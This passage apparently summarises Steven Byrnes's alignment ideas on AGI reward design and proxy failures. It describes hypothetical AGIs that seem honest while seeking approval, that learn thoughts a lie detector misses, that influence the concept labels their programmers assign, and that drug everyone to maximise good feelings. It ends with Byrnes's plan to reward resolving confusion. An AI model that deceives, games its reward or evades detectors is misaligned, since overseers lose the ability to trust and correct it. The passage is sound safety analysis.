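Each of these rewards has its own proxies. An AGI that only wanted people to feel good might strap everyone to tables on heroin drips. One that wanted approval might learn to seem honest. The detector could also respond to teddy bears, or fail to respond to some people. Because the detector is part of the reward, training could favour thoughts that it misses, so that "don't get caught" becomes "don't have thoughts that the detector recognises".

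The dilemma about updating also applies here. If programmers label the concepts only once, the labels may stop fitting as the AGI learns more, but if they keep relabelling, an AGI that understands the process can influence the labels.

Byrnes's current favourite plan is to give the AGI a strong innate dislike of being confused and a pleasure in understanding things, rather than to reward honesty directly. Combined with humanlike social drives, these might lead it to take pride in finding and sharing the truth, as Byrnes thinks they did in his own case. A reward for resolving confusion doesn't depend on a person catching lies, but he hasn't fully worked out the mechanism that would lead from there to honesty with others. He expects the plan to fail, but prefers it because the alternatives he can think of seem worse.
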